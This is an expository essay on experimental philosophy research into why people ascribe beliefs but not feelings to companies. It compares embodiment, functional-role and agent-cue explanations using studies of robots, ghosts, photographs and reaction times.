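Knobe overstates the reluctance when he says that people are happy to ascribe beliefs to the robot but unwilling to ascribe feelings to it, exactly as with a company. When Huebner asked whether the robot with a computer inside felt happy, the answers did not differ reliably from an even split between agreeing, disagreeing and doing neither. Opinion on pain was also divided. Of the 25 people who read about a human with a computer inside, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. Of the 23 who read about a robot with a human brain, 9 agreed and 7 disagreed. People find it much harder to accept that a company feels happy or sad.

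The statistics also give only limited support to the idea that people use different standards for feelings and beliefs. If they do, changing the character should affect ratings of feeling more than ratings of belief. Huebner tested for this directly and found no significant effect in either experiment (p = 0.13 and p = 0.16). The differences in feeling were significant and those in belief were not, but one could fall just inside the threshold and the other just outside, so the character may not have affected feeling more. However, he had only 22 to 28 people per character, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

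It is also unclear how much the body contributed. Knobe wrote in Scientific American that people were more likely to ascribe feelings to a character with a humanlike body, even when researchers controlled for whether it had a brain or a computer inside. But in Huebner's results, the body made a reliable difference in only one of four comparisons, pain in characters with a human brain. Replacing the brain with a computer made a reliable difference in two of four, both involving a human body. Perhaps people care more about whether there is a brain than about the rest of the body. This would fit a narrow version of the embodiment hypothesis, since a brain is biological. But people also think of the brain as the organ that does the feeling, so a functionalist can say that participants doubted whether a computer would do the same job.

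### Photographs with more and less of the body

Researchers use robots and chairs to test what happens when a thing has the wrong sort of body. In *More Than a Body*, Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when people pay more attention to a human body. Earlier writers on objectification had argued that seeing somebody as a body means seeing them as a thing without a mind. Gray and Knobe's team suspected that focusing on the body leads people to see less of some mental capacities and more of others.

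In their first experiment, 159 people in university dining halls read a short description of a student called Erin or Aaron. Some saw a photograph of the student's face, and others saw one that included the upper body. Everyone then rated how capable the student was, "compared to the average person", of self-control, planning and acting morally, and of experiencing pleasure, hunger and desire. The scale ran from 1 (much less capable) to 5 (much more capable), so 3 meant average.

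A larger experiment used portraits of ten adult film performers, each photographed clothed and naked with the same pose, expression and lighting. The researchers analysed answers from 527 people online, each of whom saw one picture. In another experiment, 66 people rated one woman shown clothed, naked, or naked in a sexual pose.

| What participants saw | Perceived experience | Perceived agency |
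|---|---|---|
| Face only → face and upper body | 3.38 → 3.65 | 3.23 → 2.90 |
| Clothed → naked | 3.18 → 3.28 | 3.26 → 2.92 |
| Clothed → sexual pose | 2.91 → 3.45 | 2.92 → 2.58 |

Showing more of the body raised ratings of feeling and lowered ratings of planning and self-control each time, though nakedness had a small effect on feeling in the larger study. Ratings of the woman who was naked but not posed sexually fell between those in the other two conditions and did not differ reliably from either.

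A picture of a naked person also gives information about her behaviour. Viewers may think that somebody who poses naked for a photographer is more interested in pleasure and less cautious than average, simply because she posed. Another experiment avoided this problem by keeping the pictures the same. Twenty-eight participants looked at pairs of women's faces, judged one woman's attractiveness and the other's professionalism, and then said which of the two was more capable of various things. A woman seemed relatively more capable of fear, pleasure and desire, and less capable of planning and self-control, when participants had judged her attractiveness than when others had judged her professionalism.

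Gray and colleagues got a similar result using only words. They described Michael as having double-jointed wrists, type A blood and a pulse of about 80, and Jeffrey as remembering names by association and finding his way using a mental map. Participants thought Michael would suffer somewhat more if a mugger attacked both men, and Jeffrey would deserve somewhat more blame if both left a restaurant without paying. Michael's blood type has nothing to do with how he behaves, so this is good evidence that thinking about the body has an effect. However, Jeffrey's description mentioned useful skills, so participants may simply have expected him to cope better.

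In the last experiment, participants chose tasks for a partner in another room, some of which involved an uncomfortable electric shock. The partner was working for the researchers and received no shocks. Participants who had seen a photograph of him without a shirt chose a shock an average of 8.0 times out of a possible 40, compared with 13.7 times for those who had seen him wearing a shirt. This suggests that attention to a body can increase concern for the person. However, the researchers didn't ask participants how much they thought the partner could feel, and they analyzed only 35 people's choices.

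Other researchers have found the opposite. *Seeing Eye to Body* reviews evidence that when people focus on women's physical qualities, they see the women as being like mindless objects. In some of that research, people rated the women lower on feeling as well as competence. Gray and colleagues suggest that hostility may account for the difference, since in one brain-imaging study only men with hostile attitudes to women showed the reduced response. They also acknowledge that the effect has a limit, since people think of patients in a persistent vegetative state as little more than bodies, yet rate them as having less experience than the dead.

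Gray and colleagues think people connect feelings with bodies because organs make most feelings possible. Skin lets us feel pain, for example, and the nose lets us feel disgust at a smell. A functionalist could agree, since the body would then be evidence of a capacity rather than a separate requirement.

### From photographs to companies

Knobe's 2011 essay combines the studies of companies, robots and photographs into one line of argument. His reasoning can be set out in six steps:

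1. People really do ascribe beliefs and intentions to companies, but they don't ascribe feelings to them.
2. People treat a robot that behaves exactly like a human being in the same way.
3. Since the robot and the human behave alike, behaviour can't explain why people ascribe feelings only to the human.
4. So the difference between their bodies must explain it.
5. When people pay more attention to a person's body, they think that person more capable of feeling.
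6. So people deny feelings to companies because companies lack the right kind of body.

Knobe offers the last step only as a possible answer. He asserts more firmly that people don't ascribe feelings based on behaviour alone, and that they use one process for beliefs and goals and another for feelings.

The brain-imaging work behind the first premise was published in full three years later, in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014). In one of two tasks, participants read statements about the mental states of a group or a person. In the other, they predicted what a group or a person would do, without being prompted to think about mental states. In both tasks, activity in the regions associated with thinking about minds did not differ in degree between groups and individuals. This gives some support to the claim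 that people really ascribe intentions to companies, but the claim that people deny companies feelings rests on the sentence ratings.

The second premise overstates Huebner's results, since people were divided about the robot's feelings. A weaker version would be enough for Knobe's argument, because people did attribute less feeling to the robot than to the ordinary human, and that difference still needs explaining.

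The third premise depends on participants believing what they read about the robot. Behaviour is also only part of a functional role, since an actor and a widower can weep in the same way for different reasons. Harry's story avoids this problem by specifying that his internal organisation is like ours, whereas Huebner's readers had to guess what went on inside the computer. Knobe argues as if the functional view were only about predicting behaviour.

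Ruling out behaviour also doesn't prove that the body is responsible. Engineers build a robot and program it to act as it does, so people may regard its smile as an imitation. "Robot" is also an everyday word for somebody without emotions, and some participants may have been responding to the word.

The largest gap in this explanation is the step from photographs to companies. Gray and colleagues asked how capable Erin was compared with the average person, who can obviously feel pleasure and fear, so participants weren't deciding whether she could feel at all. The results therefore don't show that people think feeling requires a body. Seeing somebody's shoulders might make her seem a little more sensitive even to people who believe that a ghost or a company could suffer.

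If seeing less of a body lowers ratings of feeling slightly, having no body might lower them a great deal. But no experiment with photographs tested anything close to having no body, and the clothed performers still scored slightly above the average person for feeling. The ratings of patients in a vegetative state are another reason not to extrapolate, since a strong focus on their bodies went with very little perceived feeling. To test directly whether people think feeling requires a body, researchers would have to give a body to something that people think can't feel and keep everything it does the same.

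### A rule or an association

The hypothesis also leaves open how the body influences people's answers. People might apply a rule, such as that only living things can feel, when asked about a robot or a company. Or they might associate flesh with feelings without noticing. Knobe writes that something about our faces, flesh and biological nature must be "triggering" the judgement, which sounds more like an association, while the strict claim that people ascribe feelings only to things with the right body sounds more like a rule.

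The photographs are easier to explain by association than by a rule. Gray and colleagues say it seems absurd that taking off a sweater could change what somebody can feel, and most participants would presumably agree if asked. But when Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to say things such as that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological. Those answers look more like a rule, although people can make up reasons after making a judgement.

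An association can affect someone's first reaction without changing their considered view. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, the philosophers McLaughlin and Rose observe that humanlike form, faces and voices affect our gut reactions to robots, and that we react viscerally to a humanoid robot but not to a tablet computer. Yet they insist that neither has a mind. A survey that recorded their first reactions might get quite different results from one that gave them time to think.

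Researchers could distinguish an association that people don't endorse from a rule by showing each participant both photographs of the same person side by side. In the large study each participant saw only one, so nobody had to rate the same woman as more capable of fear undressed than dressed. With both pictures in view, the difference in ratings should shrink or disappear if it came from an association, but remain if it came from a rule. For robots, researchers could describe two characters who act identically and differ only in what they are made of. People who hold a rule about living tissue should still rate them differently and be able to say why. Unless they think magic is an exception, they should also deny feelings to the enchanted chair, which most of Knobe and Prinz's participants evidently did not do.

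For companies, the test could vary the wording, as in the story about Michael's pulse. One group would read about Acme's head office, cash and distribution network, and another would read the same facts with the cash described as its lifeblood and the network as its arms and legs. A figure of speech doesn't give a company a body, so someone applying a rule should rate Acme's capacity for pain the same either way. If the bodily wording raised the ratings, readers would be relying on an association. The ratings would have to rise far above 1.8 for that association to explain most of the reluctance.

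## Experiments that vary function and body separately

A company mostly lacks both the body and the behaviour of a creature with feelings, so studying companies can't show whether people are responding to the body or the behaviour. Researchers need entities that have one without the other.

### Four combinations

In the table, an entity has the function of a feeling if it has a state with that feeling's usual causes and effects.

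| Function | Body | Example | Functional-role explanation predicts | Embodiment hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A living man | feelings | feelings |
| Yes | No | A ghost who reacts as the man would | feelings | no feelings |
| No | Yes | A corpse | no feelings | either answer |
| No | No | An ordinary company | no feelings | no feelings |

The two explanations make the same predictions about the living man and the company. The corpse does little to distinguish them, because under the embodiment hypothesis the right body is necessary for feeling but not sufficient. Their predictions clearly differ only for the ghost.

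Suppose people rate how able each entity is to feel angry. Let P be the average rating for the living person, G the average for the ghost and C the average for the company. Then:

P − C = (P − G) + (G − C)

P − G is the drop in the rating from a person to a ghost, which lacks a body but keeps the function. G − C is the further drop from the ghost to the company. A study of only people and companies measures P − C, the sum of the two drops, so it can't show how much each contributes. P − G should be about zero if the functional-role explanation is right, and nearly as large as P − C if the strict embodiment hypothesis is right. A large G − C would be harder to interpret, since a ghost is a single individual and a company isn't.

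Philosophers imagined functions without ordinary bodies long before anyone ran such experiments. Ned Block described a case in which the people of China, linked by radio, each do the job of one brain cell, so that together they work as a mind does. Many readers felt that this arrangement would have no experiences. Phelan remarks in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* that arguments over such examples took up much of late twentieth-century philosophy of mind without reaching a very definite conclusion. The philosophers mostly relied on their own reactions. Block's example also includes a billion people who already have feelings, which gives readers another reason to deny feelings to the whole.

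### Angry ghosts

In *Phenomenal Consciousness Disembodied* (2014), Buckwalter and Phelan asked ordinary people about ghosts and spirits. They compared a disembodied ghost with his living human counterpart. The ghost's states had the causes and effects that normally go with happiness and anger. According to Phelan's summary, people were no less willing to attribute happiness and anger to the ghost than to the living man. P − G was therefore not noticeably above zero. The functional-role explanation predicts this result, but the strict embodiment hypothesis does not.

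This result depends on the ghost filling the right causal roles. Phelan doesn't claim that people attribute feelings to every ghost. They would have little reason to call a ghost happy if it only drifted along a corridor once a year.

If people accept that a ghost is angry, lacking a body can't be enough by itself to make them deny that a company is angry. However, "no less willing" means only that the experiment found no difference, and it may have missed one. Stories have also taught readers to expect angry ghosts, so repeating the work with less familiar spirits would help. PhilPeople's page *Mark Phelan* lists a project in which 20 research teams repeated 40 studies from experimental philosophy and got the original result about 70% of the time.

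Which feelings a study asks about also matters. Reuter describes a survey by Weisman and colleagues (2017) that asked each participant about many capacities of a single entity, such as a beetle or a robot. The answers fell into three groups, whereas Gray and colleagues had found two ten years earlier. One group contained the bodily states of hunger, pain and fear, another contained the social feelings of embarrassment and pride, and the third contained abilities such as seeing, remembering and choosing. Someone could accept that a ghost is angry but find it absurd that it is hungry, since it has no stomach.

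The embodiment hypothesis might therefore be true of bodily sensations even if it is false of happiness and anger. It would then explain only some of the findings about companies. Attributing "excruciating pain" to Acme got one of the lowest ratings in the Pittsburgh study, and Acme's lack of a body could explain that. It would not explain well why "great joy" also got a low rating.

### What a robot is built to do

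The ghost studies remove the body and try to keep the function the same, while Buckwalter and Phelan's robot studies change the function and keep the kind of entity the same. The robot studies started from Jimmy, a robot that Sytsma and Machery had invented to compare people's judgements about different mental states.

Jimmy is a relatively simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In a later version of the story, which Sytsma gives in full, researchers put him in a room with a blue, a red and a green box that differ only in colour. They tell him to put the blue box in front of the door, and he does so without difficulty. They shuffle the boxes on each of the next three days, and he gets it right each time.

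In the original study, participants without philosophical training tended to agree that Jimmy saw red (5.15 on a scale from 1, "clearly no", to 7, "clearly yes") but to deny that he felt pain (2.54). Philosophers count both as phenomenal states, so Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't share the philosophers' category. People with a background in philosophy were much less willing to say that he saw red (3.48).

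Sytsma and Machery first suggested that people object to attributing a state to a robot only if the state feels pleasant or unpleasant. A further experiment on smells seemed to support this, since people thought a robot better able to smell something neutral than to smell vomit or bananas. Sytsma gave up this suggestion after more experiments.

In *Function and Feeling Machines* (2013), Buckwalter and Phelan proposed that the pattern reflects what people think Jimmy is for, rather than how they classify mental states in general. Jimmy's task requires him to tell colours apart, so seeing red has an obvious use, but nothing in his work requires him to enjoy bananas. When Buckwalter and Phelan changed the description of what a robot was built to do, people attributed different feelings to it. Phelan reports that people are "perfectly willing" to attribute phenomenal states to robots when the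 description brings the right functions to mind.

The robots were machines in every condition, so having or lacking flesh can't explain why changing their purpose changed people's answers. The results also count against the strict claim that people ascribe feelings only to biological things. They are compatible with the weaker claim that being alive also matters, since people could rate a purpose-built robot above an ordinary one but below an animal that did the same things.

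"Function" can mean a robot's purpose, which is what its makers want it to do, or the functional role of one of its states, which is what causes that state and what effects it has. Purpose is good evidence about functional roles. If engineers build a robot to comfort lonely people, readers can guess that it has some state that responds to loneliness. But a robot can fail to do what its makers intended, or do things they never planned, so experiments that change only the stated purpose leave readers to infer the causes and effects. A company also has a purpose, usually to make money, and an owner can describe that purpose fully without mentioning anything for which joy would be useful.

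Jimmy's score for pain is harder to reconcile with the functional-role explanation than his score for colour. In the pain story, the robot avoided a painful stimulus, which is at least part of what pain makes people do, yet participants still denied that he felt it. A defender can reply that avoidance is only a small part of pain's role. Researchers could test this by adding the other parts one at a time and checking whether the ratings rose. If the ratings stayed near 2.5 after Jimmy had learned to dread the box, limp away from it and ask for help, that would be strong evidence against the functional-role explanation.

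Participants who give high ratings to the claim that a robot "saw" something may mean less by the word than philosophers do. Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that people agreed that the robot Jimmy saw the colour only because they had no other way to say he had processed information about it. They gave participants a list of statements to choose from, including "detected green" and "saw green". Only 28% of those who read about Jimmy chose "saw green", compared with 57% of those who read about Timmy, a normal human who did the same task.

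Sytsma pointed out that 57% was suspiciously low for a human being who had just found a green box. Only half had agreed that Timmy "detected green". In his own version, with 90 participants, 42% chose "saw blue" for Jimmy and 67.5% for Timmy. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half of those who read about Jimmy chose it. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) asked whether Jimmy "experienced red", and the average answer didn't differ significantly from the answer about seeing.

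People don't seem to use "saw" merely because "detected" is unavailable, but the choice of wording does change many people's answers. The same doubt applies to feelings. A participant who agrees that a guard robot is angry might mean that it is in a state that makes it chase intruders. Researchers running experiments on function should ask participants what they mean by their answers as well as how strongly they agree.

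### Bodies that suggest abilities

In *Intuitions about consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz distinguish between thinking about an entity from a functional standpoint and from a physical one. They conclude that judgements about phenomenal states are especially sensitive to purely physical factors. In the 2026 article *Attribution functionalism*, Phelan attacks the evidence that these factors are purely physical, objecting that a body suggests abilities.

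Suppose an experimenter compares a robot that has a soft face and jointed hands with a computer in a metal cabinet. The experimenter tells readers that both run the same program and respond to insults in the same way. Readers rate the robot higher for anger. They may be responding to its body, but they may also assume that it can frown, clench its fists and turn its back, which the cabinet cannot do. The experimenter has matched the behaviour described in the text but not the behaviour that readers infer.

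Phelan ran two studies of this problem. He found that the "embodied" conditions in the main experiments carried richer "functional affordances" than the comparison conditions. Affordances here are the things an entity could do, given how the experimenter has described it. Because the bias repeatedly favoured the entity with more of a body, it would not tend to cancel out over many experiments, as random errors would, but would add up to what looks like a consistent effect of the body.

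The confound is easy to see in the story of the enchanted chair, because the chair complains, but it is harder to see when an experimenter has worded the descriptions carefully. Sytsma and Machery's matching requirement was meant to prevent this confound, but readers can imagine two quite different creatures even when the written descriptions meet it. One remedy is to ask participants what they think each entity could do and compare only descriptions that produce the same answers.

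Phelan concludes that little compelling evidence remains against what he calls extreme attribution functionalism, the view that only information about function directly guides these judgements. Even Knobe and Prinz could accept a moderate version, which is just the claim that function matters.

Discrediting the evidence against a view doesn't show that the view is true. An experiment that varied body and function together can't show whether the body had an effect. Support for the extreme view has to come from studies such as those of the ghosts, in which the ratings persisted without a body. Some of the evidence that the body has an effect, such as the study that mentioned Michael's blood type, is also hard to explain by abilities.

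Syme (2026), in a thesis on impressions of machine minds, found that appearance and content contribute independently to those impressions, which gives some support to the embodiment side. But appearance can suggest abilities, as the soft-faced robot shows, so the finding would refute the extreme view only if people had the same beliefs about what the machines could do, whichever machine they saw.

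*Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, a recent preprint, comes closer to the two-by-two design. It reports four studies with 719 participants in the UK. The researchers varied whether an agent was human or artificial and how sensitively it responded to cues in its surroundings (low, medium or high). They wanted to know whether people judge awareness by behaviour alone, or whether there is a limit to how much awareness they will attribute to a machine, however it behaves. The subtitle summarises the answer as "functionalist by default, essentialist by contrast". An essentialist here thinks that a machine can't fully have a human mental state because of the kind of thing it is.

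If the subtitle is right, whether people judge by function may depend on how a researcher asks. People may judge a machine by what it does when they consider it alone, but comparing it with a human may make them think about what it is. That would count against the extreme view, unless the comparison makes people doubt that the machine really functions as the human does. It would also suggest that the difference people see between humans and machines isn't just an unnoticed association, since it shows up in direct comparisons. However, people may be stricter about attributing feelings such as pain or joy than about attributing awareness.

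Neither explanation easily accounts for how people judge copies of animals. Reuter describes an experiment in which Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) told adults that a machine had made a perfect copy of a hamster. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far statements about physical properties, such as having a scar, and mental states, such as being afraid of a laboratory intern, applied to the original and to the copy. Those who thought the copy had all the same physical properties rated mental states an average of 1.15 points lower for the copy than for the original.

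The copy has the same body as the original and would presumably behave the same way, so neither explanation obviously predicts the drop. A functionalist could say that a feeling's causes are part of its functional role, and that Mike did nothing to cause the copy's fear because the copy has never met him. That works for fear of a particular person but less well for feelings that don't depend on the past. The copy's average rating was still well on the "applies" side of the scale, so most people's doubts were mild.

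### Did the ghost really lack a body?

The embodiment side can reply that readers picture a ghost with a body. *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents* similarly argues that psychologists of religion have wrongly played down the body, since religions represent nearly all their supernatural beings as embodied, for instance in images and myths. A participant who reads that a ghost is furious may well picture a man with a red face, and telling her that the ghost is "disembodied" may not change that.

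This reply defends only some versions of the embodiment hypothesis. A ghost that readers picture as a pale man who can walk through walls has a humanlike shape but no living tissue. If that picture is enough for people to attribute feelings to the ghost, they don't require a biological body. They would require at most a form they can imagine, and then they might also attribute feelings to a company with a cartoon mascot.

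The reply also shows that describing functions can make readers imagine a body, the reverse of Phelan's objection that describing a body makes readers infer functions. Readers told that a ghost slams doors and shakes his fist may picture him with arms and hands. An experimenter could reduce this problem by choosing effects that require no limbs. For example, the ghost might stop answering questions from the person who had wronged him, or change his mind about helping her. Researchers could also ask participants afterwards whether they had pictured anything, and look separately at the answers of those who hadn't.

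Another reply is that a ghost used to be a living person. In *How people perceive the minds of the dead*, Doyle and Gray report seven studies in which people saw a richer mind in someone who had died awake, aware or lucid. For example, they saw more mind in a person who died with open eyes, or who died awake rather than in a coma. Doyle and Gray call this "conservation of consciousness". If people see the dead as keeping the mind they had in their last moments, readers may credit a ghost with anger because he had a body when he first became able to feel it.

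An embodiment theorist could reply that people ascribe feelings only to things that have, or once had, the right kind of body. This would still explain Acme's low ratings, since it never had one. But people who die awake and people who die in a coma both had living bodies, and they differ mainly in what their minds were doing. This makes it doubtful that having once had a body explains the ratings. The studies also pose some difficulty for the functional explanation, because a dead person does nothing, yet people see more mind in some of the dead than in others.

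Researchers could test this reply by describing a spirit that had never been alive, such as a genie that came into existence inside a lamp, with the same reasons for anger as the ghost and the same reactions. If people rated the genie as low as a company, the ghost's past life probably explained his high rating. If they rated the genie as high as the ghost, a high rating would not require a former body either.

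### Proximate and remote causes

The embodiment side can also accept that people judge by function, while arguing that they learn about function from bodies. Someone who sees a dog's legs, ears and eyes expects it to run from danger, hear a threat and look for its owner before seeing it do any of these things. On this view, bodies still influence what people say about feelings, by shaping beliefs about what the animal can do.

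Phelan's extreme view allows this. A proximate cause acts directly on a judgement, and a remote cause acts on it through something else. A woman choosing a restaurant may judge it by the queue outside, because a queue suggests good food. The queue is then a remote cause of her judgement, and her belief about the food is the proximate cause. Once she has eaten there several times, the length of the queue shouldn't change her opinion of the cooking.

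For judgements of feeling, the effect of a body divides in the same way:

total effect of the body = direct effect + effect through beliefs about function

On the extreme view, a body has no direct effect on ratings, however large its total effect. Knobe and Prinz's weaker claim is about the total effect, unless one adds that the influence is "purely" physical. So a psychologist who finds that a body raises ratings and a philosopher who holds that only function affects them directly may both be right.

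The explanations would still make different predictions about how people rate entities when they know exactly what those entities can do. If having a body has no direct effect, learning that one of two such entities has a body should not change the ratings. If it does have a direct effect, a gap should remain. The ghost studies suggest that the gap is small for happiness and anger, but it might be larger for pain and hunger.

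The extreme view also needs an exception for how people judge their own feelings. Eric Thomson, who raised the example of the grandmother with pain in a missing arm, suggested that either functional conditions or simply having the experience might be enough for ascribing pain. The grandmother doesn't need to observe her own wincing to know that she hurts. She can use only the functional conditions when she judges a neighbour, a robot or a company, so Thomson's suggestion doesn't challenge the extreme view of how people judge others.

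## Explaining the reluctance by missing eyes, motion and interaction

A wasp flying at someone's face looks angry to her before she has thought about what wasps are made of or what an angry wasp would do next. The AGENCY model starts from first impressions like this one. According to the model, a few simple features are enough to incline people to see feelings in a thing. A company has none of these features, so people never get the impression that it feels anything.

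### From a cue to a judgement

In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) name three kinds of agent cue: eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour. Suppose a beetle runs across a kitchen floor and swerves when a man puts his foot down. The swerve is a cue that leads him to class the beetle as an agent. This automatically disposes him to ascribe feelings to it, so the beetle seems frightened. Slower reasoning may then endorse or override the impression. He may decide that a beetle's nervous system is too simple for fear, even though the beetle still looks frightened.

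The model uses "agent" in a weak sense. According to *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (Adleberg, 2013), a philosophy thesis that relies on the model, people who class something as an agent expect it to pursue goals and are inclined to attribute desires and intentions to it. They needn't think it can reason about what to do or tell right from wrong.

According to the model, people who class a thing as an agent typically become inclined to ascribe feelings to it, and they typically have a quick, automatic inclination to do so only if they have classed it as an agent. The model allows this quick inclination to differ from what people say when asked. Somebody may have the inclination without saying that the thing has feelings, as with the beetle. She may also lack the inclination but say that the thing has feelings because she reasoned her way to that conclusion.

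The best-known evidence that simple motion can make people see minds is a film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. For two and a half minutes, two triangles and a circle move around a box at changing speeds and seem to react to each other. Of 34 people who wrote down what happened, only one described it in geometric terms, and even she once called a triangle "he". Shapes that drift in a straight line at a constant speed don't usually have this effect. The viewers may have been speaking figuratively, since nobody believes triangles have minds. Adleberg replies that the triangles immediately look as if they are fighting, even to someone who knows they can't be.

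In four studies reported in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner found that people were more likely to see a mind in animals, robots and animated figures that moved at about natural human speed than in ones that moved faster or slower. This applied to consciousness as well as to intention and thought.

The interaction cue is more complicated than the model suggests. Earlier studies had found that one-year-olds follow the "gaze" of a faceless object if it has beeped and flashed in response to their own movements and sounds. *Contingency Is Not Enough* (Beier and Carey, 2013) tested what happens when infants only watch such an exchange. The object was a furry brown box with a light on top. An experimenter chatted to it in one version and clapped at it in another, as adults do in games with babies. Both times, the box responded with the same series of beeps.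 In a third version, it beeped while he looked silently at the floor. The box then turned to one side, and the researchers recorded whether the infants looked the same way.

In three experiments, infants treated the box as an agent after only some of the exchanges in which it responded to the experimenter, though other details of his behavior also varied. In a fourth experiment, adults who described the box in their own words showed a similar pattern. The deciding factor seems to have been whether the exchange looked social. These experiments measured whether people thought the box was attending to things or had intentions, so they bear on the first step of the model, from cue to agent, but don't show that anyone thought the box could feel.

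### Cartoons, frogs and God

A cartoon mouse has large eyes, darts about and reacts to a cartoon cat, but it has no living tissue. The AGENCY model predicts that viewers will be disposed to see it as frightened. If people ascribe feelings only to things with a biological body, they should have no such disposition. A sea sponge is the reverse case, since it is alive but has no eyes and stays where it is. Adleberg suggests that a potted plant might seem conscious if it began scooting towards a watering can, even though its leaves and stem had not changed.

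The model is harder to distinguish from the idea that people require a humanlike body, since a face is both part of such a body and an agent cue. It also overlaps with the functional-role explanation, because a thing that responds to its surroundings gives evidence of what its internal states do. These two explanations make different predictions about a stone with eyes painted on it. The eyes don't let the stone do anything new, so the functional-role explanation predicts no change in what people say about its feelings, while the AGENCY model predicts that people will be slightly more inclined to see it as having feelings.

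However, nobody seriously thinks that the stone can feel, and most adults would say that the cartoon mouse can't either. The differences between the model and its rivals therefore show up mainly in people's first reactions, and researchers who record only considered answers could easily miss them.

Despite its name, the model has little to do with perceived agency, the survey dimension that covers planning, self-control and morality. Participants in the 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner rated frogs and fetuses low on perceived agency but high on perceived experience. The frog's ratings are consistent with the model's claim that people see feelings where they see agents. A frog has eyes and jumps away from danger, which is enough to make it an agent in the model's sense, even if people rate it as a poor planner.

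God got the opposite ratings. Adleberg points out that participants had read only a short description of God as creator and source of knowledge, power and love, which might suggest planning and morality without supplying any agent cues. On this model, people would be more inclined to see God as having feelings if they watched a film in which he moved about and answered those who spoke to him. This would be worth testing because God's power and knowledge could be the same in the film as in the description.

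### Two seconds to answer

Arico and colleagues tested the model with a task that left people little time to reason. Each of 120 items paired an entity with a property, and participants had two seconds to accept or reject the pairing. The entities were mammals, birds, insects, plants, artefacts, vehicles, and moving and unmoving natural objects. The properties included feeling pain, anger, happiness and pride, as well as hunting, being alive, being made of metal and being white. The researchers combined the answers about pain, anger and happiness, which they counted as simple conscious states, and compared them across four kinds of entity.

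Adleberg gives the share of trials in which participants said yes. The last column shows how quickly they said no and follows Björnsson and Shepherd's account in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020).

| Entity | Usually shows agent cues | Alive | "Yes" to pain, anger or happiness | Speed of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | yes | yes | 70% | slower |
| Plants | no | yes | 10% | slower |
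| Vehicles | no | no | 6% | faster |
| Moving natural objects | no | no | 6% | faster |

The model predicts the large gap between insects and everything else, but the gap doesn't favour the model over its rivals. Insects have living bodies, and they flee, feed and defend themselves, so the embodiment hypothesis and the functional-role explanation also predict that people will ascribe more feelings to insects than to lorries.

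Arico and colleagues interpret a slow no as a sign that the participant was inclined to say yes, which the answer alone wouldn't show. Suppose a participant sees "ant" paired with "feels pain" and eventually says no. On their account, she has already classed the ant as an agent and is disposed to say yes, but another process opposes that answer, and resolving the conflict takes time. She has no such disposition for a lorry, so she says no at once.

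People can be slow to say no for other reasons. They hesitate over whether Peru has more inhabitants than Poland because they don't know, not because they lean either way. Even biologists find it difficult to say whether insects feel pain, whereas nobody has to think about whether lorries do. People may also take longer to reject a statement about something if it resembles things for which the statement is true. "A whale is a fish" probably takes longer to reject than "a lorry is a fish", and an ant resembles animals that do feel pain more than a lorry does. Under either explanation, the delay would come from what people know about insects and wouldn't have to be triggered by eyes or motion.

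The results for plants are the hardest for the AGENCY model to explain. A fern has no eyes, doesn't dart about and doesn't visibly respond to anyone, yet participants were slow to deny that plants feel. If a slow denial shows that people are overriding a disposition to attribute feelings, something other than these three cues must have produced that disposition. The obvious candidate is that plants are alive, which would fit a biological version of the embodiment hypothesis. Defenders of the AGENCY model could reply that plants turn towards the light and close their flowers at night, but if such slow changes count as agent cues, changes in the weather might count too. They could also say that the delay for plants has a different cause from the delay for insects, but then a slow denial isn't a reliable sign of an overridden disposition.

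The insect denials also provide less evidence than one might expect. Participants said yes to insects in 70% of trials, so the denial times come from the remaining 30%, which may disproportionately involve cautious participants or odd pairings such as a happy mosquito.

It also matters whether participants saw pictures or words. Björnsson and Shepherd write that participants saw pictures, whereas Adleberg describes the entities as words. The word "ant" shows no eyes or motion, so if participants read words, they must have relied on what they remembered about ants. A disposition that depends on memory is harder to separate from ordinary knowledge of what ants do. A fairer test would show moving pictures of things whose cues and biology conflict. On the model, people should be slower to deny pain to a robot that scurries away from a flame than to a sponge.

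### Why Acme gives no impression of feeling

Acme Corporation has no eyes and doesn't physically move. The closest things it has to movements, such as entering a market or closing a plant, take months. If people see minds most readily in things that move at human speed, a company is far too slow. The AGENCY model therefore predicts that nobody will class Acme as an agent in the minimal sense or have a quick disposition to ascribe feelings to it.

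Interaction is the least clear of the three cues. A customer who complains to Acme gets an answer, and if she writes back angrily she may get an apology, which makes the exchange longer than any with the furry box. But she will usually see, hear or imagine an employee responding, so she will take the interaction as a cue to the employee's feelings rather than Acme's. It is an open question whether a letter signed only "Acme" would have any effect.

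The model doesn't yet explain the Acme ratings. According to the model, people have no quick disposition (D) to ascribe feelings to a company. But the participants in those studies were under no time pressure and gave considered answers (J). People can arrive at J by slow reasoning, so the absence of D doesn't by itself explain why they resist saying that Acme is in pain.

People readily ascribe plans to Acme, which makes this gap harder to ignore. According to the model, classing a thing as an agent disposes people to ascribe desires and intentions to it as well as feelings. If nobody classes Acme as an agent, the fast process leads people to ascribe neither plans nor pains to it. They must then ascribe plans through the slow process, and the model needs an explanation of why that process doesn't also lead them to ascribe joy.

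When people reason slowly, they may give Acme low ratings for feelings because they look for a feeling's effects on what Acme does and don't find them, or because they check whether Acme has a body. Both may be true, but then the functional-role explanation or the embodiment hypothesis accounts for the low ratings, and the missing agent cues aren't needed to explain them.

A third answer would give the AGENCY model a larger role. Perhaps people find it hard to believe that something has feelings unless it also strikes them that way, whereas a press release can convince them that it has a plan. In *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols use a two-process version of the model to help explain why physical accounts of consciousness seem to leave something out. A description of firing neurons shows no face or movement, so a reader may accept every step of an argument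 that the neurons produce pain and still feel that the pain is missing. Someone who heard a good argument that Acme could be in pain might react similarly.

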